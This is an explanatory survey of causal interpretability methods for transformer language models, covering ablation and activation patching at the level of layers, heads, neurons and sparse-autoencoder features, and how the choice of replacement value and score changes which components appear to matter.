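# Narrowing causal tests in language models from whole layers to heads, neurons and features, with matched controls

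## Background: the parts of a transformer and how they are tested

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One of the field's main tools is the causal test, in which a researcher runs a language model on a text, changes some quantity inside the model partway through the run, and measures how the output changes. The first test of a new behaviour is often coarse. The researcher overwrites the model's whole internal state at one layer, and the behaviour fails. To find out what in that layer mattered, the researcher must then test smaller parts and compare the results with the damage that the same operation does elsewhere in the model. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with the whole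 state at a layer, then moving to finer components, and only then testing which components act on each other.

Correlations are easier to obtain than causal evidence. Suppose a simple classifier can tell from a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces on a given text) whether the model will refuse a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal, and then the classifier would succeed even if the layer under study played no part. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the activations and measuring the refusal rate. The result supports the modest claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested.

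### The residual stream as a sum

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model then converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 dimensions. It is convenient to study because a researcher can test every attention head in it on an ordinary computer.

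Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions; the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Both add something to it, so that at any one position

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + a + m$$

where *a* is the attention output and *m* is the MLP output. The running vector *x* is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer communicates with the others through it.

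The two additions happen in sequence. In the fuller version given in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attention block takes *x* as input, and the MLP takes *x + a*. Changing the attention output therefore changes what the MLP in the same layer and every later layer compute. The paper's equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling that GPT-2 applies to a copy of the vector before it enters each block. The sum is still exact because the stream carries the unscaled vector forward.

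Applying the equation layer by layer gives the state at any depth as the embedding plus everything that the blocks so far have added:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l<L} (a_l + m_l)$$

Whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components cancel information by reading it and writing its negative. Usually, though, a state late in the model still contains the contributions of the first layers, mixed into the same 768 numbers.

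### Heads, neurons and features

The attention output is itself a sum. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, 144 in all, and the heads in a layer run in parallel. Each one does two things: it works out which earlier positions to draw on, and it transforms what it finds there into something to add at the current position. Programmers usually implement the last step jointly. The code stacks the heads' results, 64 numbers from each, into one vector of 768 and multiplies that by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one per head, without changing the result:

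$$a = W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, r_h$$

Each term on the right belongs to one head, so removing a head from the layer's output means deleting its term. The code has to do this before the multiplication, because afterwards each of the 768 output numbers includes contributions from all 12 heads.

The MLP output decomposes in the same way, into neurons. A neuron here is one hidden unit of the block. It has a set of incoming weights *k*, which determine how strongly it responds to the current state, and a set of outgoing weights *v*, which form a fixed direction in the residual stream. Leaving out constant terms,

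$$m = \sum_j s_j\, v_j, \qquad s_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot (x + a))$$

where σ is a nonlinear function and *s* is the neuron's activation. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which for GPT-2 small makes 3,072 per layer and 36,864 in the model. Many newer models multiply each activation by a second, gating term, as Zhang and colleagues note, but the output remains a weighted sum of fixed directions. A head is less constrained. The vector it adds depends on the tokens it attends to, so the same head can write different content on different texts.

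Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction of its own and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train afterwards, with the language model frozen, to find such directions. It rewrites an activation vector as

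$$x = b + \sum_j a_j\, f_j + e$$

Each *f* is a feature, a learned direction. Its coefficient *a* (unrelated to the attention output above) is the feature's strength on the current token, and training pushes most of these strengths to zero. The constant *b* is an offset, and *e* is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Unlike heads and neurons, which are parts of the model itself, features depend on the autoencoder's training run and on how many features the researcher asked for. According to Zhang and colleagues, that number is typically 16 to 128 times the model dimension, which would be 12,288 to 98,304 features for a single autoencoder on GPT-2 small's residual stream.

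| Unit | Per layer | In GPT-2 small | What one unit contributes at a token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 12 | 144 | A vector within a 64-dimensional subspace |
| MLP neuron | 3,072 | 36,864 | One fixed direction times an activation |
| Feature | 12,288 to 98,304 per autoencoder | Depends on the number of autoencoders | One learned direction times a strength |

### Ablation, patching and effect

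An intervention acts on a site, which is a layer, head, neuron, feature or direction at specified token positions. The researcher runs the model as usual up to the site, replaces the value there, and runs the rest of the model on the altered state. The two main kinds of test differ in where the new value comes from.

Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over other texts, while patching replaces it with its value on another input chosen by the researcher. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations at a site may carry the information that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating the site removes all of this at once, and losing any of it could make the answer worse. Patching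 can be more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activation, inserts it into the run on the Colosseum prompt, and compares the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Both prompts are English statements about landmarks, so a shift towards "Paris" suggests that the site carries the landmark's identity.

The effect of an ablation is a difference between two scores:

$$\text{effect} = \text{score}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{score}_{\text{ablated}}$$

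With this sign, a positive effect means that the site was helping. Some effects are negative, which means that the component was working against the right answer. Zhang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the signs of their effects are reversed. A common score is the log-probability of the right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, measured in nats. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so an effect of 0.69 nats means that the probability has halved, whatever its starting value.

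Both kinds of test were in use on language models by 2020. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads one at a time from a translation model and found that only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder made a statistically significant difference to translation quality. Half of those eight improved the translations by their absence. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought in a method from medical and social statistics, which asks how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable. They changed a gendered word in a prompt, recorded how individual components responded, and then set a component to that recorded value while leaving the prompt as it was. On one set of sentences about occupations, ten heads of GPT-2 small were enough to match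 the effect of intervening on all 144. (Their "neurons" are units of a layer's hidden state, unlike the MLP neurons defined above.)

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying that component alone produces the behaviour. To test necessity with patching, Heimersheim and Nanda insert an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run and check whether the behaviour breaks. To test sufficiency, they insert a clean activation into a corrupted run and check whether the behaviour returns.

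These tests can disagree about the same component. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third. If the third needs both inputs, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary, but restoring A alone has no effect while B is still corrupted. If either input is enough, restoring one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who ran only the necessity test in this second case would conclude that neither component mattered.

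Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Three heads late in the model copy the name to the output, but ablating all three reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by only 5%, because other heads that normally do not do this job took it over. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a component. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the same point about features and concludes that necessity and sufficiency hold relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

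A sufficiency test can miss a component that matters, as a hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, inserting the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, but inserting the head's clean output does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. The head matters too, but the neuron's activation already reflects everything upstream of it, including the head's work, so a patch at a late site includes the effects of earlier components.

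### One head removed

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tests whether GPT-2 small can continue a repeated sequence of words. The model reads four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, for instance "river chair apple stone. river chair apple", and should continue with "stone". Over 200 such sequences, the mean log-probability of the right word is −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44.

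Huang then ran the model with one head's 64 numbers set to zero, and repeated this for each of the 144 heads. Huang used half of the sequences to select the five heads whose removal did the most harm, and measured their effects on the other half so that luck in the selection could not inflate the result. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. From the overall baseline, this is a drop from −0.83 to about −1.24, or from a probability of 0.44 to about 0.29. Sets of five heads drawn at random had a mean effect of 0.029 nats, which would lower the probability from 0.44 to about 0.42. The selected heads therefore matter far more to this task than a typical head does, though Huang does not claim to know what they compute.

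Now suppose that a researcher overwrites the entire residual stream after the sixth layer of the same model, and the copying stops. At each token position, the residual stream at that point is the sum of an embedding, the outputs of 72 heads and the outputs of 18,432 neurons, and the intervention replaces them all at once. One head could have carried the needed information, or thousands of neurons could have carried a little each, so the researcher still has to establish which parts were responsible. The result also lacks a control like Huang's comparison with random heads. Replacing all 768 numbers in the middle of a computation is a large disruption, and it might well have stopped the copying at the fourth or ninth layer too, or stopped some unrelated behaviour just as thoroughly.

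## What a whole-layer residual ablation shows

Researchers use the phrase "ablating a layer" for at least four operations, and a behaviour can survive one of them and fail under another. Write $x_{L,t}$ for the residual stream at token position *t* after the first *L* layers. State ablation at every position replaces $x_{L,t}$ with a constant for all *t*. State ablation at one position does so for a single chosen *t* and leaves the rest of the text alone. Update ablation removes only what layer *L* adds, so that the stream passes through unchanged and $x_{L,t} = x_{L-1,t}$. Removal of one direction subtracts the part of the state that lies along a vector *d* of length 1:

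$$x_{L,t} \leftarrow x_{L,t} - (x_{L,t} \cdot d)\, d$$

| Operation | What the model loses | What a large effect implies |
|---|---|---|
| State ablation, every position | All information about the text | The behaviour depends on the text |
| State ablation, one position | Everything accumulated at that position so far | Later layers needed something from that position at that depth |
| Update ablation | What one layer adds | Later layers needed that addition, or work badly without it |
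| Removal of one direction | The state's component along *d* | Later layers used that component, whichever layer wrote it |

The last operation is by far the smallest. In GPT-2 small, it changes only one of the state's 768 dimensions. A large effect is therefore evidence about what the state contains, but not about where it came from, because any earlier layer could have written along *d*. A small effect is ambiguous, because the same information may also lie along other directions, or a later layer may write it again.

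### Why overwriting every position locates nothing

After layer *L*, the model has no access to the text except through the states at that layer. Its output is therefore a function of those states alone:

$$p = F_L(x_{L,1},\, x_{L,2},\, \dots,\, x_{L,T})$$

Here $F_L$ stands for all the remaining layers and *T* is the number of tokens. Setting every state to a constant *c* changes the output to $F_L(c, c, \dots, c)$. This expression doesn't depend on the words of the prompt, so all prompts of the same length produce the same output. This is true for every *L*, even if each position receives its own constant, such as an average over other texts.

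On Huang's repeated-word task, the model would produce the same probability distribution after every sequence, although the right word differs from one sequence to the next. Ablating layer 1, 6 or 12 would therefore stop the copying in each case. The measured effect could still vary with depth, because $F_L(c, \dots, c)$ is a different fixed distribution for each *L*, and some of these give common words more probability than others. A peak at some layer would reflect how the later layers respond to a meaningless input, not where the copying happens. Similarly, a model with constant states cannot react to a harmful request, so its refusals disappear along with everything else that depends on the prompt.

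Patching has the same limitation. If the researcher inserts a second prompt's states at every position of any one layer, the model produces exactly the second prompt's output. This is useful for checking the code, since any other result means there is a bug.

The cut can be incomplete when the model generates more than one token. Suppose a researcher overwrites the prompt tokens' states after layer 6 and then lets the model generate an answer. Each new token also passes through layers 1 to 6, where attention heads can still attend to the prompt's intact early states. To close that path, the researcher has to overwrite the states at the generated positions as well.

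### One position at a time

Overwriting a single position leaves other paths open, so differences between layers can be informative. In "river chair apple stone. river chair apple", the identity of "stone" is available only at its own position in the early layers. At some depth, attention copies it to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Overwriting the state at "stone" breaks the behaviour if done before this copying but should do little afterwards.

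A whole-layer residual ablation shows where the needed information is at a given depth, but not where the model computed it. If ablating the residual stream after layer 6 has a large effect, the relevant contribution might come from layer 6, layer 2, or the embedding.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used single-position states to study how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, restores states instead of destroying them. In the first, clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every state. In the second, corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third run, they repeat the corruption but restore one clean state,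 at one position and one layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is that state's indirect effect.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, to about 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. States at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects in the final layers. This is unsurprising because, as Meng and colleagues note, restoring the very last state restores the output by construction. The site at the subject was a discovery because it is in the middle layers, well before the token position where the model makes its prediction.

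To find out which blocks had supplied the information in that state, Meng and colleagues restored the attention and MLP outputs separately. Restoring one block at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers together, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. The MLP effect peaks at a plotted layer of 17, which means that restoring layers 13 to 22 together had the largest effect.

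To test more directly where the computation happens, the researchers restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring those from higher layers kept most of its effect. So a clean early state helps mainly because later MLPs compute something from it, and by the higher layers the result is already in the residual stream. Freezing the attention outputs instead had no similar effect.

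From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Some individual cases differ from their averages. When the model names the company behind "Windows Media Player", for instance, the decisive token is "Windows".

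### Tracing and editing

The tracing results motivated ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing what a model states as fact. ROME alters the output weights of one MLP so that a subject, such as the Space Needle, becomes associated with a new answer, such as Paris. Meng and colleagues applied it at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the traced effect, and on one benchmark the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. They took the success of such edits as support for their account of where facts are stored.

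If that inference is sound, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They traced each fact, edited it at nine layers, and compared the strength of the tracing effect with how well the edit worked. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

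Part of the result may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But when Hase and colleagues tested three other editing methods, the layer explained 68% to 78% of the variance and tracing again added almost nothing. They also tried different editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the goal resembled the tracing experiment, which was to make the model give the right answer when the subject is noised, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

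Hase and colleagues also set the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero at the subject's tokens and measured how much the answer's probability fell. These ablation scores predicted edit success no better than the scores from restoring states, so the problem is not specific to restoration. The same paper shows that the width of the window affects where a fact appears to be. A ten-layer window is cut off near the bottom of the model, so the value plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Many facts therefore seem to peak at layer 5, and with a narrower window those peaks move towards layer 1.

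Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a forward pass carries factual information. But editing depends on where a change can override that information, and they argue that knowing the first may reveal nothing about the second. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to, which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 is weak evidence that layer 18 held the fact before the edit.

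More recent work supports the broad site more than the exact layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four showed the early MLP site at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose their edit layers by measuring edit success directly. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) also selects edit layers another way, using gradients instead of tracing. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to pick a range of layers to edit, and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

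The wording of the prompt can move the peak just as far. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the traced peak for the Eiffel Tower's location was at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third version. These few examples are not a systematic measurement, but they suggest that it is unsafe to tie a fact to a single layer based on a single prompt.

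### Deleting and swapping layers

Update ablation keeps everything that earlier layers wrote, and models usually retain most of their accuracy under it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, and in a second experiment ran two neighbouring layers in reverse order. They tested the models on a million tokens of ordinary text and reported that they retained 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy.

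The first layer is the exception. Without it, the models spread their predictions over many tokens and became useless. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, so deleting it gives every later layer an unfamiliar input. The last layer matters more in some models than in others. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of what these layers do can happen in either order. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an earlier deletion experiment in which only the first layer was crucial and removing any other had a barely perceptible effect.

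Seeing a behaviour fail after deleting layer 1 tells a researcher very little about that behaviour, because almost any behaviour would fail. A small effect from deleting a middle layer is also inconclusive, because later layers may compensate for the missing one (self-repair).

A layer that barely changes the average over ordinary text can also matter to a particular task. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the attention and MLP weights of one layer to zero, which removes its update, and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems. Removing any one of a few layers, chiefly layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, lowered accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the worst single deletion lowered accuracy by only 10–30%. The same layers were critical in the base models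 and in versions with three kinds of further training.

This is better evidence than a single score would be. Qwen without layer 23 still wrote fluently and still answered most of the trivia questions it could answer before, so the damage was not general. By contrast, deleting layer 1 in Qwen, or either of the first two layers in Llama, left the models unable to produce coherent text. However, some of the gap between the two tasks could reflect output length and have little to do with reasoning. A worked solution to a mathematics problem runs to many tokens, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer, whereas a trivia answer is short.

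### Zeroed states in a study of ambiguous words

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied words like "bank" in sentences that give them different meanings. For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's states for the word and the distance between its next-token predictions. They then zeroed the residual stream at one layer and recorded how much of the separation disappeared in later layers.

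They never zeroed the earliest layers, protecting the first two, three or four in different versions of the experiment. This was meant to ensure that the results reflected how the model processes the sentence, not a break in the flow of information from the embeddings. It is a sensible precaution, given how models respond to losing the first layer. The number of protected layers made only a small difference to the results. The effect was most consistent in Llama-3.2-3B, where protecting more layers went with slightly greater damage.

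Zeroing a layer had different effects in the three models. In GPT-2 small, zeroing any layer in the first half removed nearly all of the separation between states, but zeroing a late layer removed only about 10%. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing any layer before about layer 30 of 64 removed all the separation between predictions, and the loss then declined smoothly to about 10% for later layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the states lost only 4–14% of their separation, while the predictions lost 95–100% of theirs at every depth.

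Scott and colleagues contrast this near-total loss with the 72–95% retention that Lad and colleagues had found, and conclude that disambiguation depends on different layers in different models. The difference could also come from the choice of operation alone. Lad and colleagues deleted individual layers, and deleting layer 10 leaves the contributions of layers 1 to 9 in the stream. Scott and colleagues zeroed the residual state, which after layer 10 discards the contributions of all ten layers. Protecting the first four layers does not change this, because zeroing the state after a later layer still erases their contributions.

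The methods section specifies the layer but not the token positions, so it is also unclear how much of the input the zeroing removed. Zeroing every position would have left the model unable to tell the two sentences apart, and the loss should have been complete at any depth. But the losses in the late layers of GPT-2 and Qwen were only 10%, so either some positions kept their states or the percentages include something that the zeroing did not affect. The interpretation of the depth profiles depends on which of these is true.

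Their patching experiment is easier to interpret. They copied the state at one position from one sentence of a pair into the other and measured what share of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the source sentence. In GPT-2 small, the share rose from about a third in the early layers to 97% in the late ones. This shows that late states still carry the word's meaning, even though the two meanings have moved closer together again by simple geometric measures. The rise itself does not show that late layers compute the meaning. If the model predicts from the patched position, the share has to approach 100% with depth, because fewer layers remain to bring in information from the rest of the sentence.

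### What to record before refining a layer result

Most of these ambiguities come from details that take a line each to write down:

- The operation, as a formula: whether it replaced the state, removed the update or subtracted a direction.
- The exact point in the layer (before attention, between attention and the MLP, or after both), and whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1.
- The token positions, including whether the intervention continued on tokens that the model generated.
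- The value that went in, and the texts it came from if it was an average.
- The number of layers changed at once. An effect from a window of ten belongs to the window.
- The score before and after, for the behaviour of interest and for at least one other behaviour, with a few samples of the text that the damaged model writes.
- The effect at every depth, since a result at one layer means little without its neighbours, with the first and last layers marked.
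- The results for individual prompts and for rewordings of the same prompt, as well as the average.

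## Choosing the replacement value and the outcome measure

Before comparing sites, a researcher has to decide what value to insert and how to score the output, because either choice can change which site seems to matter most. There is no standard choice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same.

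### Five replacement values

$A(x)$ is a site's normal activation on a text $x$, $M(x)$ is the model's output, and $M_A(x, a)$ is the output when the researcher sets the site to $a$ instead.

| Method | Value inserted | Question it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the site added nothing at all? | The site may never be zero in normal use |
| Mean | Average of *A* over a set of texts | What does the site's variation across those texts contribute? | The average may resemble no real activation |
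| Resample | $A(x')$ for a randomly drawn text *x'* | What if the site carried information about another text? | The new information may contradict the rest of the state |
| Noise | The activation, or the token embeddings, plus random numbers | How much does the output suffer if this information is degraded? | The model never met such noise in training, and some information survives |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm | How well could the model do without information from this site? | The researcher has to fit a new constant for each site and task |

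Resample ablation is patching with a randomly drawn text, and some authors use the two names interchangeably.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method in the table. Its constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where *D* is the distribution of texts for the task. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's next-token probabilities are from the original ones and is zero when they are identical. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

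### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and looked for a feature involved in induction. In induction, the model continues a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" it predicts "B". The best candidate was active on the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find which attention head activated it, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time over 2,000 such sequences.

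Zero ablation of head 3 reduced the feature's strength by 57%, and zero ablation of head 6 reduced it by 12%, which looked like a circuit of one head and one feature. Under mean ablation, the feature became 7% stronger when head 3 was ablated and 1% stronger when head 6 was, and no head changed it by more than about 14%. The researcher attributes the difference to Gemma's training, in which no head's output was ever exactly zero, so zeroing one gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. The mean is a more typical value, and inserting it removes only the variation in the head's output.

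*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives a decomposition that makes this more precise. A head's output is its average over some reference texts plus a part that depends on the current text:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, and mean ablation removes only δ. If removing δ alone does not weaken the feature, the 57% drop must depend on losing μ, which is the same on every text. The later computation may be reacting to a strange input, as the researcher thinks, or μ may simply add a fixed amount to the feature's strength. Either way, the zero result is not evidence that head 3 detects repetition. The mean result does not show whether many heads each contribute a little or several can stand in for one another, and the researcher did not try resampling. Ablating head 6 weakened a different feature by about 30% under both methods, so the methods can agree, even in this layer.

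Zero and mean ablation should agree when μ is close to zero, and evidence from several models fits this. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated small sets of units chosen for grammatical tasks and correlated the accuracy lost under zero ablation with the accuracy lost under mean ablation. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are nearly zero. It was 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero, and 0.766 in Gemma. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads most important for school mathematics problems lowered the score by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation. There is therefore more reason to run both ablations on GPT-2 or Gemma than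 on Llama.

Mean ablation can also be too weak to be useful. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero ablation because the mean variants that were practical to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore limits its claim to necessity under complete removal.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, examined the units of attention heads, which are the individual numbers in each head's result before the output matrix. Most units have values that cluster around zero, but some have a peak elsewhere, and a few have two peaks. With two peaks, the mean can lie between them, at a value the unit rarely takes, so they proposed inserting the most common value instead. When a random half of the units in Mistral 7B were ablated, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with the most common value, 50% with the mean, 48% with zero,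 and between 18% and 27% with values from random texts. The ranking was different in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, where setting 90% of the units to zero reduced accuracy less than setting them to their most common values.

### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can remove information about the text, which they call deletion, or give the model false information, which they call spoofing. The false information can make the model treat the text as some other text, or it can conflict with the rest of the model's state and produce activations that never occurred in training.

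One of their examples has a classifier with two possible inputs and one component that distinguishes them. If the component supplies no information, a reasonable prediction gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite, even though the component held the same information in both cases.

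Zero, the mean and a randomly resampled activation contain no information about the current text, so if one of them does more harm than another, the excess can't be due to lost information. The optimal constant does the least harm of any fixed value by definition. It also does no more harm than resampling, because the expected loss under resampling is an average over many inserted values, and an average can't be below the minimum. Optimal ablation therefore comes closest to measuring the effect of deletion alone, though some spoofing can remain if every possible value misleads the model a little.

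Li and Janson measured each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs on the "Mary and John" sentences that Wang and colleagues used. As a standard for comparison, they patched in activations from the same sentence with different names, which leaves most of the context intact.

| Replacement | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with the yardstick |
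|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation's effect is about nine times as large as optimal ablation's, and most of it is spoofing. The rank correlations matter more for choosing sites. Inflating all effects equally would not change the order of the components, but zero ablation's rank correlation with the yardstick is 0.590, so it orders them quite differently. The yardstick isn't ground truth, though, because, as Li and Janson point out, the renamed sentence still shares most of its words with the original, so the inserted activation can reveal something about the text.

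The method also separated important layers from unimportant ones much more sharply in tests of factual recall. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the noisy subject. The peak recovery from a window of five attention layers at the last token rose from 20.2% of the lost probability under noise to 42.6%, while the average in the middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

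Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. A constant fitted for one head may not be optimal when other heads are ablated too, so the researcher has to refit it for each set of heads. Fitting can also produce a constant that helps the model do the task. If most of the prompts had the same right answer, the best constant might raise the logit of that answer. Varying the answers and measuring the effect on texts not used for fitting reduce this risk.

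### Adding noise or swapping a word

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting prompts in the tracing experiment of Meng and colleagues. To corrupt "The Eiffel Tower is in", one can add noise to the subject's embeddings or change the subject to "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak.

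On the "Mary and John" sentences, with the second "John" corrupted, the two methods also detected different sets of heads. Head 10 (counting from 0) in the first layer helps the model notice that a name has occurred twice, but noise made it appear to harm performance.

To find the cause, Zhang and Nanda examined the heads that copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. After a swap, they still attended to whichever name was now correct. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the clean outputs of the heads that normally guide them recovered 104% of the logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise, because the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

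Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping when a suitable word with the same number of tokens exists. The choice of which word to change also affects the results. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three name-copying heads, while changing the two earlier names revealed all three with almost every method.

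### One circuit, many scores

A circuit is a set of components, and often the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a task. To measure its faithfulness, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the "Mary and John" task by replacing the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

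Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several ways. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores were also lower when they ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's description. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the typical score to nearly 150%, which would mean that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's does. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

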